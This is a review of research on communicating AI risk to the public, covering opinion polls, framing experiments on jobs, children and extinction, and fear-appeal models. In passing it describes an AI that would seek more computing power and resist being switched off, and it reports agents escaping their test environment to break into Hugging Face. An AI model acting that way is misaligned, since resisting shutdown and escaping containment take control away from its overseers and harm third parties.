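# Public communication about AI risks: framing, fear appeals and sustained engagement

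## What AI risk messages are and how their effects are measured

Public communication about AI risk means telling people outside the field that artificial intelligence may do serious harm, and usually asking something of them. The harms range from lost jobs and computer break-ins to existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or permanently take control of the future from humans. Psychologists have studied warnings about smoking, climate change and nuclear war for decades. Research on AI warnings is only a few years old, so much of the advice on how to phrase them still comes from experience with other dangers.

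### Senders and kinds of message

Messages about AI risk come from several kinds of sender. Researchers sign open letters and publish surveys of their colleagues. Companies warn about their own products in safety reports and in essays by their chief executives. Campaign groups ask for specific policies. PauseAI, for example, holds protests calling for a halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems. Teachers work more slowly. At BlueDot Impact, for example, facilitators take students through a course on AI safety. Video makers such as Robert Miles, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, explain one idea at a time to anyone who watches.

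People do not trust all of these senders equally. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The poll cannot show whether that distrust weakens an executive's warning. It might not, since a person who cautions against his own product is speaking against his commercial interest.

The messages vary as much as their senders. Wilson used four texts in a small pilot experiment on AI outreach, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. One appeals to expert opinion, citing a survey of 2,700 AI researchers, most of whom put the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe at 5% or more. Another gives a causal explanation of how the harm would come about. In it, an AI with the goal of designing a nuclear power plant would try to get more computing power and avoid being switched off, because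 both help it finish the job. The third is an analogy, taken from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, about a child who inherits a company and has to hire adults to run it. The fourth is a story in which people gradually lose control. Other messages make plain demands, such as slowing down or passing a law, or report real incidents, such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Each message has a frame, which is the aspect of the issue it emphasizes. Trippenbach and colleagues have tested how much the choice of theme matters.

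### From the 2023 letters to the calls of 2026

The modern campaigns began soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their largest systems for at least six months. More than 1,000 technology leaders signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no remedy, so people who disagreed about the pause could still sign it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among those who signed.

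Wilson thinks the subject then mostly dropped out of the news. He recalls that when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, the press focused on corporate intrigue and gave safety little attention. No count of articles supports this impression, but it fits a problem campaigners often report, that a letter makes news only once.

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. It argues that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should therefore stop anyone from building it.

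By September 2026, warnings about AI were coming from inside the companies building it. NDTV reported that month that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had quit and warned that AI could kill all humans. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for external evaluators within AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. President Trump, by contrast, has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, an ABC News report reposted by The Pulse of NH. The report adds that he met technology leaders at the White House and said that they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

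### What a message can change

Whether any of these campaigns worked depends on what they were supposed to change. Researchers distinguish at least seven outcomes:

- Attention: people notice the message and stay with it. A video maker can measure this as viewing time.
- Belief about risk: how severe people think the harm would be and how likely they think it is. Surveys often ask about concern instead, which is a feeling and can part company with the belief.
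- Salience: how high people rank the issue among the problems that matter to them, as distinct from how worried they say they are when asked.
- Policy support: agreement with a particular law or rule.
- Intention: what people say they will do, such as write to a representative.
- Behaviour: what they actually do, ideally with a record to show it, such as a donation or a place on a course.
- Persistence: how much of any earlier change remains weeks or months later.

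A good result on an early step in the list may not carry over to later steps, because people can drop out at each one. For illustration, if 60% of the people who pass one step also pass the next, fewer than 5% would remain after the six steps from attention to behaviour.

Each outcome also depends on different things. A sound argument can change what people believe about AI, but the issue's salience also depends on how pressing their other concerns are, such as paying rent. People can state an intention in a survey with almost no effort. Behaviour requires time, someone to contact and some idea of what to ask for. Persistence depends on whether anything reminds people of the message after it ends.

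Belief in AI risk, worry about it and support for regulation do not always go together. A 2023 survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, which Wilson cites, found that 22% of US adults thought it moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years, while 72% worried little or not at all about AI risks. Wilson takes this gap to mean that people have not grasped what their own beliefs imply, and that outreach could correct this, but some may simply see no use in worrying. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 86% of adults wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, far more than regard extinction as a high risk. People can want safety standards because of hacking or jobs without thinking about extinction, so a campaign that wins support for regulation has not necessarily persuaded anyone about existential risk.

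### Concern and salience in 2026

The widest gap in current polls is between concern and salience. Pew Research Center, which has the longest series on concern, asked 3,488 US adults on 22–28 June how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel (*American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). Of these, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Concern has risen considerably among students and other young adults, as the title of Pew's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) indicates. TechRadar reports that among people under 30, the share more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, while the share more excited than concerned fell from 25% to 11%.

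In Quinnipiac's national poll of adults, released on 30 September, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned when asked "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, adds these figures and concludes that 73% believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That is a generous reading, because "could potentially" sets a low bar and "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer to give. When Ipsos, for ABC News and the Washington Post, asked 2,545 adults on 9–13 October to rate the risks from the growth of AI, 33% called human extinction a "high risk", compared with 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% for the loss of many jobs.

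Other questions show broad unease. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll, published on 8 October, in which 64% held that view. The size of the party divide depends heavily on the question. Pew found that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in the Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September.

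Salience, the importance people give an issue relative to others, is distinct from their opinion of it. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) reports both measures for the same 1,012 likely voters, interviewed on 11–14 June. When asked whether "on balance, artificial intelligence will be more helpful or harmful for humanity", 43% said harmful and 36% said helpful. When asked to choose "the biggest issue facing the country today" from a list, 1% chose artificial intelligence and another 3% put it second, while 29% chose the cost of living first. Echelon repeated the question in July, and AI received 2% of first choices, a change well inside the margin of error (Puck, *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline*, 2026).

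In its survey of 1–19 July, Gallup (2026) asked, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", and people answered in their own words. Gallup's running table of answers to this question, *Most Important Problem*, has no separate row for AI. In autumn 2026, 1% of respondents named the closest category, the advancement of computers and technology, while 26% named government and 17% named the cost of living.

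AI can look like a leading national fear when a survey asks about it directly. Chapman University gives Americans a long list of possible fears and asks how much each one frightens them. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that in the spring 2026 data, AI "harming the political process" ranked third and AI "hurting the economy" seventh, the first time AI had entered the top ten. These results are consistent with Gallup's because people readily say that AI frightens them when asked about it, but few bring it up unprompted.

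The midterm elections of November 2026 mostly fit the same pattern. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from exit polls that AI data centres, the large buildings that house the computers, were a major factor for over half of voters. Nearby data centres seem to influence votes more easily than AI in general does.

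### How researchers test a message

Polls measure public opinion but are poor at showing what changed it. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. The pause letter and the extinction statement both appeared between those dates, but so did GPT-4, and millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time. The share has hardly changed since then (51%, 50%, 52%). The 2025 book had no visible effect on it, although nobody knows what the share would have been without the book.

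In any before-and-after study of opinion, other events in the same period may have caused the change. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected local officials in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and a separate sample of 504 a year later, after the release. Support for regulating AI rose significantly, most of all among Republicans, but the researchers say they cannot rule out other influences during that period.

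Asking people the same question twice within an hour rules out most outside events as the cause of a change in their answers, but the repetition itself can affect the second answer. Echelon asked its June sample about having an AI data centre built in their community, presented six common complaints about data centres and six arguments in their favour, and then repeated the question. Support rose from 27% to 31%. The favourable arguments may have caused the increase, or people may have softened their second answers because they sensed the survey's purpose. Echelon can't separate these explanations without a group that answered twice and read nothing in between.

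A randomised message experiment provides a comparison group. The researcher randomly assigns people to see either the message or something else, often a text on an unrelated subject, and then asks everyone the same questions. Because assignment is random, the two groups are alike on average in age, politics and prior worry, so a difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce is the effect of the message. To measure whether the effect lasts, the researcher surveys both groups again some weeks later.

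Random assignment only supports comparisons between the groups in a study. Wilson randomly assigned 100 Americans to the four texts, 25 to each, and afterwards asked them how the reading had changed their concern. Of these readers, 79% reported more concern, and about 80% reported more support for federal regulation. Wilson concludes that short explainers shift opinion readily. But every group read a text, so the study can compare the four texts but can't show how much any of them changed opinion. The readers also estimated their own change straight after reading something plainly meant to alarm them, and many people will report the change that seems expected of them.

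How participants are recruited also matters, though less for experiments than for polls. Wilson recruited 80 of the 100 participants through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take surveys, and the rest were friends and family. Roser leaves such opt-in samples out of his comparison of polls because they can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but Pew got 3% when it put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. Errors like this make opt-in samples unsuitable for estimating how many people hold a view. In an experiment, both groups come from the same pool, so they can still be compared, but other people might not react in the same way.

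Focus groups are used earlier, while a message is still a draft. A moderator shows the draft to perhaps six to ten people and listens to their reactions. This brings out misunderstandings and objections that a survey writer would not have thought to ask about. Wilson heard similar objections in arguments with friends, who kept saying that every new technology sets off a panic, or that a machine has no desires and so no reason to turn on anyone. A focus group is too small to show how common an objection is, and one confident talker can sway the others.

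### The standardised difference

Experiments use different scales, so researchers convert their results into a common unit, the standardised difference, or d:

d = (average with the message − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation, pooled here across the two groups, measures how widely individual answers spread around their group's average. Suppose people rate their concern from 0 to 100. Those who did not see the message average 50, those who saw it average 56, and the standard deviation is 20. Then d = (56 − 50) ÷ 20 = 0.3.

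If the answers follow the usual bell curve, an effect of d = 0.3 (0.3 standard deviations) means that the average person who saw the message is more concerned than about 62% of those who did not, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. It does not mean that the message persuaded 62% of its audience. If we pair one random person from each group, the one who saw the message will be more concerned in about 58% of pairs.

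The same d can look large or tiny in a headline, depending on what percentage of people would give the answer without seeing the message. Assume a d of 0.3 and a bell curve again. If 30% of those who did not see the message are "very concerned", about 41% of those who saw it will be. If 1% of those who did not see it would name AI as the country's biggest issue, about 2% of those who saw it would.

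Detecting small effects also requires large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true d of 0.3, a researcher needs about 175 people in each group. With 25 readers per text, Wilson could expect to detect only differences of about 0.8 or more between any two texts. The story about gradual loss of control raised self-rated concern the most and the causal explanation raised it the least, but the differences among the four texts were not statistically significant (p = 0.179). Wilson also reports an effect size of 0.228 and takes it as evidence that the texts had a moderate impact. That number is Cohen's f, which measures how far apart the four groups' averages are, so it does not show how reading the texts compares with reading nothing.

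## Which harm a message names: extinction, jobs or children

Someone who worries about several harms from AI still has to put one first in a headline or on a placard. Communication researchers call the effect of this choice emphasis framing. When a message draws attention to one side of an issue, people give that side more weight when they form an opinion, even if they have learned nothing new.

### How emphasis changes an opinion

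A common way to model this treats an opinion as a weighted sum of the things a person has in mind:

opinion = (weight 1 × value 1) + (weight 2 × value 2) + …

Each value is how good or bad the person thinks one consequence would be, here from −5 to +5. Each weight is how much that consequence counts at the moment, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a woman expects AI to improve medicine (+3) and to destroy jobs (−3). If both count equally, her overall view is 0. She then reads an article about layoffs, which makes her think more about jobs, and the weights shift to 0.3 for medicine and 0.7 for jobs. Her view is now 0.9 − 2.1 = −1.2, although her beliefs have not changed.

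New information can produce much the same result. If the article convinced her that job losses would be worse than she had thought (−5 instead of −3) without changing the weights, her view would fall to −1. Most real articles both give new information and change the weights to some degree, and a survey that measures only her overall view cannot separate the two effects.

Nearly everyone has thought about losing a job or bringing up a child, so a message about either can work just by emphasizing what people already believe. Far fewer people have thought about how AI might kill everyone, except when watching films. A message about extinction probably has to introduce the belief as well as emphasize it, which is harder to do in one sentence.

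### Eighteen messages on six themes

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) directly compared six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They wrote 18 messages, three on each theme, and on 20 and 21 October 2025 asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their local representative.

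Jobs ranked first among the themes, children second and existential risk last. The three messages about children had the most similar scores, so wording mattered least for that theme. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

The abstract describes existential risk as the weakest theme "across all demographics", which overstates the result. The theme ranked last or second to last in most groups, but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, the age group of most interest to anyone who teaches students.

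Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, in which a speaker says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero, in the middle of the themes tested. The wording of a single message about extinction could similarly have lowered or raised that theme's score.

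The researchers come from organisations with a stake in the answer. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public awareness of AI risk. The other partners were the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the campaign agency Blue State, according to the Centre's *From catastrophic to concrete*. These affiliations don't suggest that the team wanted to play down extinction, since the paper treats it as a real danger and looks for a way to win policies against it. But the team wrote the messages that lost, and it had already argued on psychological grounds that extinction messages fail, partly because people avoid thinking about death. It presents the test as validation of that argument.

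### What a best-worst score means

Trippenbach and colleagues used best-worst scaling, also called MaxDiff. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly picked messages from the set of 18, and chose the most and least compelling of the four. Every message therefore appeared about three times per respondent and about 3,500 times overall.

In its simplest form the score is:

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

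In an invented example, respondents see a message about jobs 3,500 times and choose it as most compelling 1,225 times and as least compelling 525 times. Its score is (1,225 − 525) ÷ 3,500 = +0.2. A message about extinction that is seen equally often, but with those two counts swapped, scores −0.2. If people chose at random, each message would be chosen as most compelling a quarter of the time and as least compelling equally often, so it would score zero.

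When people rate each message from 1 to 10, many give high ratings to everything, and some are stricter than others. Best-worst questions make them choose between messages, which reveals differences that ratings would hide.

Because of the forced choice, the scores also can't show how effective the messages are, only how they compare with each other. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores average zero however good or bad the messages are. Suppose the jobs message would raise the share of people who sign a petition from 10% to 30%, and the extinction message would raise it from 10% to 25%. Both are very effective, and the jobs message wins. If the jobs message instead raised the share only to 11% and the extinction message left it at 10%, both would be nearly useless, but the jobs message would still win and the scores could be identical.

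Trippenbach and colleagues had no comparison group, so they cannot tell which of these cases is closer to the truth. They also didn't record petitions or letters. Their respondents predicted what would move them, which people are not always good at. The team's own focus groups are a reason for caution, because participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

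### Experiments with a comparison group

For *Framing Affects Support for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) ran an experiment with three groups of Americans in May 2024. One group read a mock news article about the benefits of AI, another read an article of about 400 words about its risks, and a control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. Both articles covered health care, work, public safety and education.

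On seven-point scales, the article about risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points and their support for developing it further by 0.67. The article about benefits raised them by 0.40 and 0.24. The risk article therefore moved these opinions at least twice as far as the benefit article. It also raised people's ratings of the importance of federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the benefit article did not lower them. Readers of the risk article also became less confident that science solves more problems than it creates, a side effect that campaigners may not want.

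Palm and colleagues removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the comparison group had no article, so they could not screen it the same way. The remaining readers may have been more attentive than the comparison group, which could explain some of the difference between them. The risk article also combined several harms, so the results don't show which of them affected readers.

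A much shorter message had much less effect. Bingaman and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, showed some people a sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Of those who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 59% of those who read a hopeful sentence and 58% of those who read neither. Adding pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference.

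Even messages about jobs do not always make people more worried. In March 2024, Anil Menon and a colleague named Zhang told randomly chosen groups of Americans that experts expected job-threatening AI to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that the people given the early date were not significantly more alarmed than those given the distant ones. Menon called beliefs about automation "stubborn". A theme can outperform others because people already agree with it, and for the same reason another message on it may change very little.

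### The winner depends on the list

Other tests have ranked the harms differently. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder on the forum LessWrong, summarises a randomised trial that the campaign research group Social Change Lab ran with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about different harms, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers scaled the scores relative to the highest one, so the 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act.

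Trippenbach and colleagues did not test an environmental theme, so the theme that won the British trial could not have won theirs. In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, a website that runs psychological studies, asked 403 people about 16 concerns. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked clearly above the rest, and none of these was among the six American themes either. Clearer Thinking did not ask about the environmental effects of AI or the harm data centres do to their neighbours.

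Extinction did badly in both tests that measured willingness to act. The tests used different methods in different countries, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. Which harms rank highest is much less certain, because the ranking depends on which harms the researchers included and possibly on what was in the news at the time.

How a message is built may also matter as much as its theme. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* describes a dial test, in which listeners turn a dial from 0 to 100 to show how persuasive they find each moment. Of five policy messages, the highest-scoring named someone responsible, a concrete consequence and a remedy. Hopeful messages without a culprit or a plan did well while people were listening but much worse when people thought about them afterwards. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that theme matters more than tactic, but a one-sentence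 message leaves little room for a culprit, a consequence and a remedy.

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) goes further and advises communicators to move away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harm, and instead explain how people can design AI to serve the public. The research included 8,255 participants in interviews, group discussions and survey experiments, according to the institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). However, it ended in August 2024. Its aims were to reduce bias and widen access to AI's benefits, so communicators who want to slow AI down might need different advice.

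### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics object to extinction messages whether or not they work. In June 2023, shortly after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called such warnings a "ghost story" that hijacks attention from the problems regulation has to solve. An editorial in *Nature* argued the same month that talk of AI destroying humanity suits technology companies and hinders regulation of the harm AI does now. The first objection is distraction, because people and governments have limited attention and a speculative catastrophe uses it up. The second is hype, because a company that calls its product dangerous enough to end the world is also advertising its power.

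Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first charge in three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a fourth read nothing. Everyone then rated both the existential and the present risks.

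The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. A theme that comes last in a contest can therefore still change people's beliefs, though not necessarily their actions.

The results for present harms were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause present harms. In the second, they lowered ratings of how serious those harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests three or four will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the 0.42-point drop narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.051). They ran the third experiment partly to check this result, and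 found a change of 0.11 points in the other direction, well within the range of chance. The figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

This is good evidence that a few headlines do not make people care less about present harms, but it answers only part of the charge. People taking a survey can rate every danger as serious, while a minister with one bill to introduce or an editor with one front page has to choose. The idea that people have a finite pool of worry also concerns longer periods than the few minutes of an experiment.

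Decisions by governments and funders in 2023 give some evidence on whether warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October after months of talk about extinction, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI and had warned that talk of extinction diverts resources, called the order "quite comprehensive". In August the Ford Foundation had given her organisation $1.33 million over three years, more than double its 2021 grant. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four discussions of risk concerned subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that existing bodies were better placed to handle the other harms. These facts do not show what would have happened without the warnings, but they do not suggest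 a general loss of interest in present harms.

The charge that extinction warnings are hype is partly about the senders' motives, which experiments on readers cannot reveal. A warning can also be true even if the sender's motive is bad. The charge fits the company heads who signed the 2023 extinction statement much better than it fits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The company heads gave up nothing by signing, because the statement proposed no remedy. MIRI wants governments to ban the product, so it is unlikely to be issuing warnings to sell it.

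### The case for naming extinction openly

The main advocates of plain speech about extinction are MIRI and ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs legislators. The aim of MIRI's 2024 communications strategy, written by Gretta Duleba, is to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development. Duleba wrote that many people in other organisations agree in private but offer a watered-down version in public. She said MIRI would be blunt because audiences can tell when someone is trying to manage them. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares argued that listeners take their cue from the speaker, and that a speaker who seems embarrassed to mention extinction leads them to conclude that it is an embarrassing thing to believe.

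Besides honesty, this case rests on the idea that a remedy should match the reason for it. Age checks on chatbots might satisfy a worried parent, and retraining or a payment might satisfy a worker who has lost his job, but none of these would slow the development of an AI that could escape human control. Supporters who joined a campaign because of jobs would have no particular reason to protest if legislators kept the retraining and dropped the limits on AI development. If extinction is the reason for the limits, campaigners therefore have to say so before negotiations start.

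Even an opponent of these groups partly supports the argument from honesty. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction, while disagreeing deeply with them. It objects to organisations that survey the public to find whichever messages will turn people against AI. Message testing does carry that risk, but a campaigner who believes that AI threatens both jobs and human survival can honestly use it and begin with jobs. It becomes dishonest when the campaigner doesn't care about the harm he is talking about.

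Some evidence suggests that naming extinction directly can work. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues against leading with extinction in public, but it credits a three-person team at ControlAI with persuading more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures. In March 2026, the organisers of an event at Harvard about MIRI's book surveyed 89 people before and after a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development goes on unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

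These audiences were unusual. Legislators in a private meeting and students who give up an evening have time to ask questions, and 93% of the Harvard audience already agreed on arrival that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Neither case had a comparison group that heard about jobs or children instead. Still, both cases suggest that warnings about extinction can persuade people in a conversation, even if the same warnings don't work on a placard.

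### The case for leading with present harms

Trippenbach and colleagues make the opposite case. They argue that voters rank AI low and that politicians will not resist a powerful industry over such an issue. They recommend linking AI to things people already care about. In the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI.

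They also point to internet searches for "AI regulation", which stayed close to zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the British summit. Searches rose in August 2025, when the press reported that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, were suing OpenAI. His death seems to have raised interest in regulation, which three years of warnings about human extinction had not done. But the researchers call search data volatile, and a lawsuit gives people a reason to look up regulation that an open letter doesn't.

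*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares a protest with a petition. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is not quite fair, because signing a petition takes less effort than travelling to a march, and the townspeople had a single local decision to defeat. A march against data centres might not have drawn a large crowd in London either.

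Opinion trends are weak evidence for either side because accounts of the same survey conflict. According to the LessWrong post, the Seismic Foundation found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation, cite the survey as evidence that this concern has held steady at around 60%. Until someone reconciles these figures, neither can show that extinction messages have backfired.

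Some communicators try to name several harms in sequence instead of choosing one. The research firm Engagious played messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), recommends that speakers start with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then move on to a recent incident, then to catastrophic risks, and finish with specific regulations.

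In the first round, the part of the script about catastrophic risk worked poorly. It relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that risks people had dismissed as conjecture in July now seemed real to them.

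The comparison between rounds is suggestive at best. Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, including an admission that the subject sounds like science fiction. It also did not assign people to the two scripts at random or report how many took part. Still, the result fits the weighted-sum model, because an incident gives people the belief that an extinction message would otherwise have to create from nothing.

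### Does support carry over to catastrophic risk?

Starting with jobs or children helps prevent catastrophe only if the support it wins extends to measures against catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues think it can, because public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against more dangerous systems. Their model is environmental policy, in which separate complaints about air, wildlife and energy grew into one political cause. They call this only a plausible pathway, and warn that a campaign could get no further than age limits for chatbots.

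*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* adds a British example of a narrow harm leading to a broad law. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died, her father campaigned against the harmful material that Instagram had shown her, and the Online Safety Act that followed covered far more than the original complaint. But the Act still deals with what online services do to their users, which is very different from controlling how companies train AI. The post itself calls the overlap with rules for frontier AI its "least proven" claim.

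The amount of overlap depends on which remedy one thinks necessary. Someone who believes that testing, audits and incident reports would make advanced AI safe enough can welcome a child-safety law that requires them, whatever its supporters' aims. The same law does very little for someone who agrees with MIRI that only a halt would be enough, and it may set them back if legislators then consider the matter closed. Much of the quarrel over themes comes from this disagreement about remedies.

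Researchers could test carry-over directly with a simple experiment. They could randomly assign people to messages about jobs, children, extinction or an unrelated subject, then some weeks later ask their views on a measure that makes sense mainly as protection against catastrophe, such as an international limit on the size of training runs. None of the experiments described above did this. Hoes and Gilardi's published results concern the effect of extinction headlines on worry about present harms, not the effect of messages about present harms on concern about catastrophe.

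The closest evidence comes from Engagious. In its first round, participants supported six proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The proposals included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. If that holds more widely, a campaign for these measures may not need to convince anyone of the risk of extinction. A halt to AI development was not among the six, so the finding is little evidence either way about MIRI's remedy. Some conservative men worried that American rules would leave China free to carry on, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement. They had heard about present and future harms in the same session, so it is impossible to tell which persuaded them.

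## How fear appeals work and how well

A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat so that fear will motivate people to take a recommended action. Nearly all experiments on fear appeals concern health or road safety, where most people already know about the danger and some remedy exists. Someone warning about AI can't assume that the audience knows about the danger or that a remedy exists.

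### From tooth decay to Witte's model

In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high-school students one of three illustrated lectures on dental hygiene. The mildest dealt with cavities, while the most frightening warned that neglected teeth could lead to paralysis or blindness. A week later the researchers asked the students how they were looking after their teeth. The share whose habits had moved closer to the advice, minus the share whose habits had moved further from it, was 36% after the mildest lecture, 22% after the middle one and 8% after the most frightening.

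Janis and Feshbach thought that frightened students were defending themselves. They described three such defenses, according to Simpson's *Appeal to fear in health care* (2017): people stop paying attention, turn against the speaker, or later forget the message and play down the danger.

Janis and his colleagues explained this by treating fear as a drive, like hunger. Fear is unpleasant, so people keep doing whatever relieves it, such as brushing their teeth. If the advice leaves them frightened, they look for relief elsewhere, for example by deciding that the speaker was exaggerating. On this account, a moderate amount of fear should work best, but experiments in the 1960s did not support this. As Simpson recounts, more frightening messages generally produced stronger intentions to act, although people's behaviour did not change to match.

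Howard Leventhal proposed in 1970 that people respond to a threat in two ways at once. They act to reduce the danger, which he called danger control, and they try to reduce the unpleasant feeling, which he called fear control. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung can reduce the danger by quitting and the fear by turning the page. Leventhal's account explained how a message could frighten people without changing what they did, but it did not predict which response would be stronger.

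Ronald Rogers concentrated on danger control. In his protection motivation theory (1975), people protect themselves when they believe that a harm is severe, that it is likely to reach them and that the recommended action works. In 1983 he added a fourth belief, that they can carry out the action. People weigh all this against the action's drawbacks and what they enjoy about carrying on as before. Fear itself has only a small role in the theory.

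Kim Witte combined the two approaches in a 1992 article, "Putting the fear back into fear appeals". Her extended parallel process model uses Rogers's beliefs to predict which of Leventhal's two responses a person will have. The model has since become the usual starting point for research. Limbu and Huhmann (2024), in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, found that almost three times as many vaccination studies relied on it as on Rogers's theory.

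### Witte's model step by step

A person who sees a frightening message first judges how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to affect them (susceptibility). Together, these judgments make up perceived threat. If either the severity or the likelihood seems trivial, the person loses interest and stops evaluating the message.

If the threat seems serious, the person becomes afraid and starts to think about the remedy. Perceived efficacy consists of response efficacy, the belief that the recommended action works, and self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry it out. For example, a smoker may be sure that quitting prevents cancer but also sure that he can't quit.

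When both beliefs are strong, the person turns to danger control. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026) counts looking for more information as danger control, not only the final action. When either belief is weak, acting offers no relief, so the person turns to fear control and avoids the subject, denies the danger or rejects the message.

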